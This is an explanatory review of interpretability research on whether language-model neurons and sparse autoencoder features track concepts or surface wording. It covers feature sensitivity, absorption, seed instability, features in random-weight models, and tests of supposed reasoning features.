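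The essay estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure isn't directly comparable with the essay's estimates because models and tools have both changed since then.

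A neuron can have one main job and still respond to more than one token. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the finished neuron's inputs might call them a mixture, but its training history suggests that they are related. Another neuron, for the Titanic, sometimes activated in passages that seemed unrelated, but the next word was often "boat". The labeling tool missed the connection because it used only the preceding text.

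These examples make the essay's interpretation plausible, but they also show how much it depends on judgment, since an ingenious reader can find a link between many pairs of inputs after seeing them. *Media Monitor* also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, since one can name what most parts respond to without knowing how they work together.

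Shone and Dunlap studied neurons through their outputs, which can change only in strength and sign. They examined the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which lists the words that an internal state tends to make a model say, then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

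A label based on the texts that activate a neuron can miss what the neuron does. The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the word "John", but an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention "John". For a neuron like this, which words activate it and what it does are almost separate questions, so its consistent output doesn't establish that "John" in a prompt would activate it.

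Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons, without any extra training, usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using the neurons to steer the model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods.

### Predicting when a neuron activates

Tigges and colleagues tested the case for neurons more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of when each neuron activates. Given only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

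This comparison is easy because it uses random text. If a neuron activates strongly in one of 1,000 ordinary passages and the judge wrongly picks 5% of the others, the judge would pick about 50 wrong passages along with the right one. Related passages would be harder still, since a description such as "Colorado" gives little information about how the neuron responds to Denver or Utah.

The group also ran two more demanding tests. In the first, they used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. In the second, they could use the descriptions to write passages that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron for Colorado also occasionally responds to "Tornado".

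These descriptions fit strong activations best. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or, on the negative side, below the 3rd. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore seem to matter less. This supports Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are about as sparse as SAE features.

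In response, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed more neurons for each token but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Goodfire, where Tigges and Cammarata work, had also left out a shared expert that handles every token. When inneratom-ai included it and ranked all the active neurons together, the same model needed 12% of them instead of 7.8%.

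The response also raises the possibility that neurons in expert blocks look so selective because the router has already sorted the tokens that reach them. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post does not report this check for the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

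The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons at each token to keep its predictions almost intact. So even if nearly every neuron has a describable job, no short list of neurons could account for everything the model does with a word like "bank", though far fewer than 286,000 may be enough to account for one particular answer.

The choice of text could also affect what a neuron appears to do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations, and questions how far results from one collection of text apply there. A neuron that seems to have one function in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text may have another that rarely appears in that text. Cammarata's 90% estimate also lacks an independent test, although inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to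 provide one.

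## How consistently a feature responds to its concept

SAE features come without labels. Someone has to work out what each one responds to, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Large dictionaries contain millions of features, so a language model now does most of this reading.

Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write a short explanation of a feature from a set of tokens that activated it. Claude then used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on 540 new tokens, and they scored the feature by the correlation between the predicted and real values. In another test, which takes less compute and is now common, a judge model uses the explanation to sort passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 passages of each kind per feature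 and took the judge's accuracy as the score.

Many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations, so Bricken's group sampled evenly across each feature's range of activations. One member of the group rated how well the samples fit a single explanation, without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Strong activations fit the explanations better than weak ones.

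### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

The Arabic-script feature was unusually easy to check because the Unicode standard defines which characters are Arabic. Bricken's group could calculate how much more likely each token was in Arabic script than in text generally, without relying on people to interpret the examples. This calculation gave both the 81% specificity and the 0.74 correlation with the script.

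Some of the misses occurred because another feature covers part of the concept. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character in two, this feature activates only on the second piece, and a different feature activates on the first. A flawed definition of the concept can also make a feature seem inconsistent. A feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38 with the group's definition of base64. The group attributes this mostly to the definition, which also counted hexadecimal strings, although a separate feature responded to those.

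Most concepts have no such definition. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check its specificity, the researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of its activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Nearly all of the strongest activations occurred on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones occurred on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

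*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. This objection is compatible with the ratings, because weak activations can greatly outnumber strong ones. If the feature activates on 1,000 passages and only the 100 with the strongest activations are about the bridge, the label is wrong for 90% of the passages even though it fits all the strongest ones. Anyone who uses the label therefore needs to say how strong an activation must be to count.

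The feature also responds to inputs about the bridge that share little or no wording. According to Anthropic, it activates on discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton's group trained the SAE only on text. A list of English tokens could not explain these responses. At least for this feature, the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" is one of several inputs that activate the same internal direction.

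These examples suggest that the feature responds to many kinds of references to the bridge, but they don't establish how often it misses one. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that sensitivity was hard to measure. Their main evidence for it was that the feature activated on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

### Measuring the misses

Suppose a collection of text mentions the bridge 1,000 times and the feature activates on 300 of those mentions. The 20 strongest examples would all be about the bridge, and they could be the same 20 if the feature activated on all 1,000. Rating more activations wouldn't reveal the 700 misses, because the sample only includes passages where the feature activates. To find misses, one has to start with texts about the concept and check whether the feature activates.

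For each feature, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short passages that activated it, with ten tokens of context on either side, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. They left out the feature's description because it might be wrong, and if a feature then didn't activate, either the feature or the description could be at fault. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. For a watermelon feature, the originals included a sentence about an expensive Japanese variety, and a new passage described a watermelon-eating contest.

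The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the scored features did well. But of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, whose labels would normally be trusted, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (1.7%) on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with interpretability (0.24) and hardly at all with how often a feature is active.

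The generated passages could have been poor imitations, so the researchers ran a blinded check. Annotators compared a feature's real examples with another text and judged how similar it was. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one unrelated. They rated 83% of the real texts that did activate it "indistinguishable". With just 24 real texts, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

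The check makes bad imitations an unlikely explanation for most of the misses, but the features may still not have been behaving arbitrarily, because a feature can track a distinction that people overlook. Bricken's group found three base64 features in one dictionary, and the third followed no obvious rule until it turned out to respond to strings that encode ordinary text. Those strings look much like any other base64 to a human annotator, so a feature like this could score badly on Tian's test while responding fairly consistently to its own concept. The misses would still surprise someone relying on the label "base64".

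Eight features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero. Three of them may have failed to activate because the generated passages began with the words that should have activated them, so there was no earlier text to provide context.

### Wider dictionaries and the filter

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The trend remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features were active, and it also appeared in the seven types of SAE they tested at smaller sizes. At a given size, SAEs that used more features per token had higher sensitivity.

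These averages cover only part of each dictionary. A feature had to activate at least 15 times in two million tokens, which excludes rare ones. It also had to activate on at least 90% of its own examples after the researchers had cut them down to short snippets. Most features in the wide dictionaries failed to qualify:

| Features in dictionary | Share excluded |
|---|---|
| 65,000 | 51.0% |
| 131,000 | 59.4% |
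| 262,000 | 66.6% |
| 524,000 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 78.8% |

The snippet rule is reasonable, because a feature that needs a long context would fail on any short passage, however well written. But it means the scores describe features that depend mainly on nearby words. In the widest dictionaries, roughly four out of five features were not reliably active even on their own examples once most of the context was removed. A word or short phrase is often not enough to activate those features, and this matters more for the question of lexical triggers than the average scores do.

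The filter probably also makes the decline look smaller than it is. Tian and colleagues report that filtering raised average sensitivity in the smaller SAEs from 0.83 to 0.98, and the filter removes more features from wider dictionaries. They found the same downward trend with other cutoffs, so its direction doesn't depend on the 90% rule.

### Feature splitting

A broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. This is called feature splitting, and it is one reason features change with dictionary size. In Bricken's dictionary of 512 features, a single feature covered base64. With 4,096 features there were three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode text. The digit feature seems to exist because the tokenizer normally merges neighboring digits into one token. After a single-digit token, the next character is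 therefore unlikely to be another digit, and the model can use this in its prediction.

Splitting is fairly harmless when the pieces are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Each feature alone misses many L words, but together they cover them well. A feature that seems to cover its whole concept but has exceptions nobody would think to look for is a more serious problem.

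### How a specific feature silences a general one

Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because the right answer is always clear. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 appeared to respond to tokens that start with "S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. Yet it did not activate on "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

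This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model's vector at "snake" contains a direction **s** for "starts with S", and its vector at "short" contains **s** plus a perpendicular direction **w** for the word itself. Both directions have length 1, and we ignore the rest of each vector. An SAE with one feature for **s** and one for **w** reconstructs "short" with two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the second feature instead points along **s** + **w**, it reconstructs "short" by itself with an activation of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

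For this to work, the first feature has to stay off on "short". If its reading weights are **s** − **w**, it gives 1 on "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favors the version in which "starts with S" has an exception. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption because the specific feature absorbs part of the general one.

The real features fit this explanation. Feature 1085's direction overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510's did. But feature 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 typically was on other words, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating feature 1085 badly hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating the rest had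 no significant effect.

They also produced absorption deliberately, using a toy dataset with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that one specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's feature stopped activating whenever the specific concept was present. In real models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no choice of dictionary size or sparsity eliminated it.

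The exceptions are probably common words, because a word can absorb part of a general feature only if it has a feature of its own, and SAE training mostly gives such features to common tokens. Checking a "starts with S" feature on a few unusual words could therefore miss the problem. Absorption may also help explain why sensitivity falls in wider dictionaries, which have more specific features to take over from the general ones. Tian and colleagues did not measure how many of the misses they found were caused by absorption.

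A linear probe for the first letter did better than the corresponding SAE features, so the model has the information. Watching a single feature may therefore be an unreliable way to detect a concept, even when the model represents it.

### Features of untrained models

A more basic worry is that an SAE might produce convincing features even if the model has learned nothing. In an early check, Bricken's group shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. They found many features for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but couldn't make much sense of the others.

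In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs for the trained models with SAEs for versions with random weights. A judge model used automatic descriptions to pick out the tokens that activated each feature. In the largest model, the judge did about as well on features from the random versions as on those from the trained one. In the small models, it did worse on the random versions, which fits Bricken's earlier result.

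Random networks can have describable features because they treat each token consistently. The vector for "nature" may be random, but it is the same each time, and later layers carry it forward. An SAE can therefore learn an easily described "nature" feature that has nothing to do with training. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the judge's performance dropped nearly to chance.

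Trained and random models did differ in the entropy of their features' activity over tokens. The group calculated this for each feature as −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is token *i*'s share of the feature's total activation. The entropy is 0 if one token accounts for all the activation, and about 3 if 20 tokens contribute equally. It generally stayed low in random models but rose from layer to layer in trained ones, so later features in trained models depended less on particular tokens. Entropy doesn't measure meaning, since a feature that responded to everything would score very high. But high entropy together with a good description score suggests that a feature covers more than one word.

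Heap and colleagues say their results don't imply that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. Features' effects on the model's output are further evidence that some features reflect learning, because SAE training ignores that output. When Bricken's group gave Claude a feature's description, Claude could tell which tokens the feature made more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. A regularity in the text alone would not produce that match, because the match depends on how the trained model uses the feature.

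### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE but left the language model intact. In one version, they fixed every feature's decoder direction at a random value and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they did the same with the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates a feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

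The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The close results for interpretability and editing depend mainly on the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than its name suggests. A direction made of 0.8 parts random vector and 0.6 parts learned vector satisfies the rule and still has a cosine of 0.6 with the learned vector. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

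The fully frozen versions, a stricter test, did noticeably worse on most measures. They explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scored roughly 0.6 on editing facts instead of 0.72 to 0.74. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The exception was concept detection, where an SAE with random directions matched the trained one at 0.70. That test uses the best feature for each concept from more than 70,000 candidates, so a few are likely to fit by luck. Finding one feature in a large dictionary that tracks a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

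Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Evidently, an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still split them into the wrong features. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

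### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE's dictionary lists the concepts a model uses, retraining the SAE from a different random start should produce much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs trained from different random starts and counted a pair as shared if both their reading weights and their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for a layer of Pythia-160M and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries.

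Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The closest match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of its features. A search that finds no feature for a word in one SAE might therefore find one in an SAE trained with a different random seed.

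Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, though they compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary than either of the two above. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

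Unstable features, which another training run would not find, tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions but only 11% of those for stable features. Stable features included single words and groups of synonyms as well as broader concepts. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

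Unstable features may still reflect something real. One person can describe positions on a map using north and east, while another uses northeast and northwest. Both descriptions are correct, but they have no direction in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupied largely the same region of the activation space, and they reproduced the effect with artificial features confined to a plane. The real region spans around 60% of the dimensions, far more than a plane, so this effect may explain only some of the instability.

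Far fewer features were stable when the group trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights instead of a trained one, although automatic descriptions could still get high scores. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. A standard ReLU SAE had 81% stable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately than a TopK SAE. Even a stable feature can fail to activate on the same words in every run, because the sparsity penalty that stops "starts with S" from activating on "short" doesn't depend on the seed.

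## Trigger words: inserting them, rephrasing them and planting them in training

In ordinary text, a concept and the words people use for it usually appear together, so a feature that responds to either one will seem to respond to both. Researchers can separate the two by inserting the words where the concept is absent, or expressing the concept in different words, and checking which one the feature responds to. Some groups have also trained models to link a chosen phrase to a chosen behavior, so that they know what the phrase does before they examine the model's internals.

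### Features said to represent reasoning

The most extensive test of this kind concerns features that supposedly represent reasoning. Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they answer, full of words such as "wait" and "however". Several groups have searched SAE dictionaries for features that correspond to the reasoning behind these words.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) compared solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems. They picked ten words that the model used much more often and that seemed to signal reasoning. These include "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however", according to AIRI, the Moscow institute where the group works. The group then scored 65,536 features from one layer of a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. A feature scored well if it was more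 active around the ten words than elsewhere and its activity was spread over several of them. The researchers read the examples for the top 200 features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Features score higher if they are active around certain words, so the score can't show whether a feature responds to reasoning or to the words. The group offered two further kinds of evidence, one of which came from steering experiments. Amplifying the most successful feature raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. This was the best result among ten features, nine of which the group had chosen because they improved scores on another mathematics test.

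The other evidence came from comparing models. The group trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and adapted it in stages to reasoning texts and to the reasoning model. None of the 46 features had a close match in the original SAE. Only 4% had one after the SAE was adapted to reasoning texts alone, compared with 51% to 60% after it was adapted to both. This counts against the simplest lexical explanation, that the features merely detect the word "wait", because such detectors should have appeared as soon as the base model read texts full of "wait". However, a match required a cosine of at least 0.7 between the features' directions, and the group acknowledges that training may have rotated some directions past that limit.

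Other researchers run a model on texts with and without reasoning and keep the features whose activity differs most. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared Pythia models solving mathematics problems step by step with the same models answering directly. Copying a small set of features from the step-by-step runs into the direct runs raised the log-probability of the answer. But texts with reasoning also differ from other texts in their wording, so this method picks up differences in wording as well as in reasoning.

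### Inserting the words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features chosen by contrast. Their reasoning texts came from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out reasoning. For ordinary text they used the Pile, a large general collection. They cut everything into passages of 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, and calculated

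d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of how much the activation varies within the two groups. This quantity is known as Cohen's d. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates for that model, layer and collection.

The insertion test then has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average activation on them, and do the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
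2. Insert a few of the top-ranked items into 500 ordinary passages. Ma and colleagues did this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or replacing random words with them.
3. Calculate d again, this time between the altered and the unaltered passages.
4. Classify the feature by its largest d over the eight methods. A value of 0.8 or more makes it "token-driven", 0.5 to 0.8 "partially token-driven", and 0.2 to 0.5 "weakly token-driven", provided the shift is statistically significant. The remaining features are "context-dependent".

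Suppose a feature averages 2 on the unaltered passages, with a standard deviation of 4. With "wait", "so" and "let" added at the start, it averages 5, with a standard deviation of 5. The pooled standard deviation is √((16 + 25)/2) ≈ 4.53, so d = 3/4.53 ≈ 0.66 and the feature is partially token-driven. If scattering the same words gives a d of 0.1, the classification stays the same, because only the largest d counts.

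Now suppose the feature averages 15 on real reasoning texts. The inserted words then raised it by 3 units, only 23% of the 13-unit gap between ordinary text and reasoning. The value of d would be 0.66 whatever the feature's average on reasoning texts, so it measures whether the words have an effect but not how much of the response to reasoning they explain.

The table shows how 100 candidates from each of five models responded when the reasoning texts were mathematics solutions:

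| Model and layer | Strong (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Weak (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Ma and colleagues tested 22 such configurations and report that 45% to 90% of candidates responded to inserted tokens. That range covers the 14 main configurations, and including the other eight widens it to 43% to 96%. These percentages don't reflect how strongly the candidates responded, which varied widely. In the two Gemma 2 models, no more than 8% of the candidates responded strongly.

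Counting only the strongest of eight responses inflates the result very little by chance, because each group has 500 passages. If inserting tokens had no effect, d would vary from sample to sample by about 0.06, and the largest of eight values would reach 0.2 less than 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that the comparison was with unaltered text. Inserting unrelated words in the same places would have shown how much of the shift comes from disrupting the passage.

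For Gemma-3-12B, the configuration with the most unresponsive features, the group also reports raw activations. The median across the candidates was 26 on ordinary text, 69 with inserted tokens and 144 on reasoning text, which suggests that the tokens closed only about a third of the gap for a typical feature. The corresponding averages were 417, 550 and 558. Inserted tokens account for nearly the whole difference in these averages, but some features are far more active than others and dominate them.

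### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A feature that ignores inserted tokens may still respond to a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples to the idea that they detect reasoning. From each feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, Gemini proposed a description of what the feature detects. It then wrote passages that fit the description but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning passages that were meant to keep the content.

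A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature rose above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped when it had three false positives and three misses, or after ten rounds.

The group examined 248 features this way in the main configurations and 126 further cases in the others. None of the features qualified as a reasoning feature.

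Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B activated on a first-person solution to a problem about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. It did not activate when Gemini rewrote the solution in an impersonal style, keeping the same subtraction. But it activated on a passage in which the narrator "thoroughly organized" some power cables after stocking a break room with coffee. The feature seems to respond to a way of narrating steps, regardless of what the steps are.

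Other examples are more doubtful. One of the passages "without reasoning" explains that tourists who want to reach a ruined temple first need to cross the jungle and then a river. Working out the steps toward a goal is planning, which *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts as one of five kinds of reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One original text shows how to multiply 63 by 400 by first multiplying 63 by 4, but its paraphrase only mentions that shortcuts make large multiplications easier. Failures on texts like these are weak evidence about the feature.

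The standard is also strict, since a feature must activate reliably on reasoning, stay inactive on text that only sounds like reasoning, and stay active under any rewording that preserves the logic. Suppose a feature tracks reasoning well but misses 10% of paraphrases at random, roughly the miss rate that Tian and colleagues found for SAE features in general. Over 50 attempts, it would have about an 89% chance of producing at least three misses, which is half of what Gemini needed to disqualify it.

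But most of the features failed much faster than that. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, 75% produced three counterexamples of each kind within two rounds. That means at least three misses in ten paraphrases, although Gemini could use the first round to improve the second. Running the same search on a feature with an uncontroversial label, such as the one for Arabic script, would show whether any feature can pass.

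The way the group chose the candidates also limits the conclusion. Mathematics solutions differ from general web text in subject and format as well as in reasoning. In the Gemma 3 models, the group's two collections shared only 11 to 32 of each 100 candidates. Most candidates were therefore probably specific to one collection, and there was little reason to expect them to represent reasoning in general. The tests included the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but the group chose its candidates by contrast, so the tests don't directly assess the 46 features.

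Steering doesn't settle the question either. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and that this alone could change how it continues. The longer reasoning and better scores in the earlier study therefore fit both interpretations. In their own small experiment, they amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, one of which lowered accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is worse than guessing among four options, so steering at that strength probably damaged the output in general.

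Despite these objections, Ma and colleagues are still right that a difference in activity between two kinds of text is not enough to label a feature "reasoning", because wording can produce the same difference. This doesn't mean that the models lack internal representations of reasoning, and the group doesn't claim that it does. Reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass the test alone.

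### Why sparsity favors a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an SAE might represent cue words such as "wait" and lose the content of the reasoning. They treat the vector at some point in a reasoning text as the sum of a cue and this content. The cue has the same direction every time, while the content differs from text to text and is spread evenly over many perpendicular directions.

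The theorem assumes an ideal dictionary with one feature for each of these directions, which could reconstruct the vector perfectly if there were no sparsity penalty. With a penalty of weight λ, the best activation for each feature is the vector's component in that direction minus λ/2, or zero if the component is less than λ/2.

Suppose the cue has length 1, the varied content has a typical length of 1, and the threshold λ/2 is 0.2. The cue's feature then has an activation of 0.8. If the content is spread over four directions, it typically extends about 0.5 along each. Much of that exceeds the threshold, and the features retain on average about half of the content's squared length. If the content is spread over 100 directions, it typically extends only 0.1 along each. Nearly all of these values fall below the threshold, so the features retain only about 1% of the squared length, while the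 cue's feature still has an activation of 0.8.

The retained share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. A similar result holds for TopK SAEs, because a fixed number of active features can cover only a small part of a large space. Absorption has a different cause, since it requires a specific feature, such as "short", that can take over from a general one, such as "starts with S". In the theorem, nothing replaces the varied content, which is lost because it is spread too thinly to justify the penalty.

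The theorem's weak point is its assumption that reasoning is spread so evenly. Real solutions repeat certain steps, such as subtracting two quantities or checking a special case. An SAE could learn a direction for each common step and then represent that step as efficiently as it represents "wait". Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for their experiments and note that it doesn't describe the full training process.

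### Features for longer stretches of text

If SAEs trained on single tokens use up their few active features on wording, one remedy is to average the vectors over a longer stretch of text before training the SAE. A word that appears once in 100 tokens then contributes a hundredth of its vector to the average, while a quality present at every token keeps its full strength. At least two groups tried this in 2026.

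Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the residual stream over each conversation turn (one message from the user or the assistant). They trained one SAE on these averages and another on single tokens, both for the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. The most active single-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, a property of the whole reply rather than any single word.

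The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two sets of features, and it chose the turn-averaged features as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to identify the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with single-token ones, which often recorded specific phrases. Averaging therefore loses detail about wording. The group describes these results as early.

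Wang and colleagues averaged Qwen3.5-9B-Base's activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained one SAE to reconstruct a chunk's average, a second to predict the average of a neighboring chunk from the same document, and a third to do both. Predicting the neighbor should favor shared subject matter over exact wording, since two passages about the same event may share few words.

A judge model reviewed ten strong examples for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. A feature passed if at least six examples shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the pattern. With the SAE that reconstructed chunk averages, 34.8% of features passed, compared with 17.2% for a standard single-token SAE. Another test used pairs of passages that came from the same document but shared few words. Given one passage, the SAE trained to predict neighbors ranked the other in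 the top five search results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best single-token SAE.

They also tested the problem Ma and colleagues had raised. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without backtracking. For each of five kinds of reasoning, they selected one feature per SAE and set a cutoff so that at most 5% of unrelated documents exceeded it. A language model then rewrote each test passage in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the usual words, and the other kept some of the words but removed the reasoning.

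With the usual words removed, the chunk-level feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages. The two single-token SAEs detected fewer than 5%, no better than the false-positive rate the cutoff allowed on unrelated text. However, the test put the single-token SAEs at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed the words that activated their features from the backtracking passages and added those words to the passages without reasoning. They did not tailor the texts to the chunk-level features in the same way. On the original passages, one of the single-token SAEs had the highest overall detection rate.

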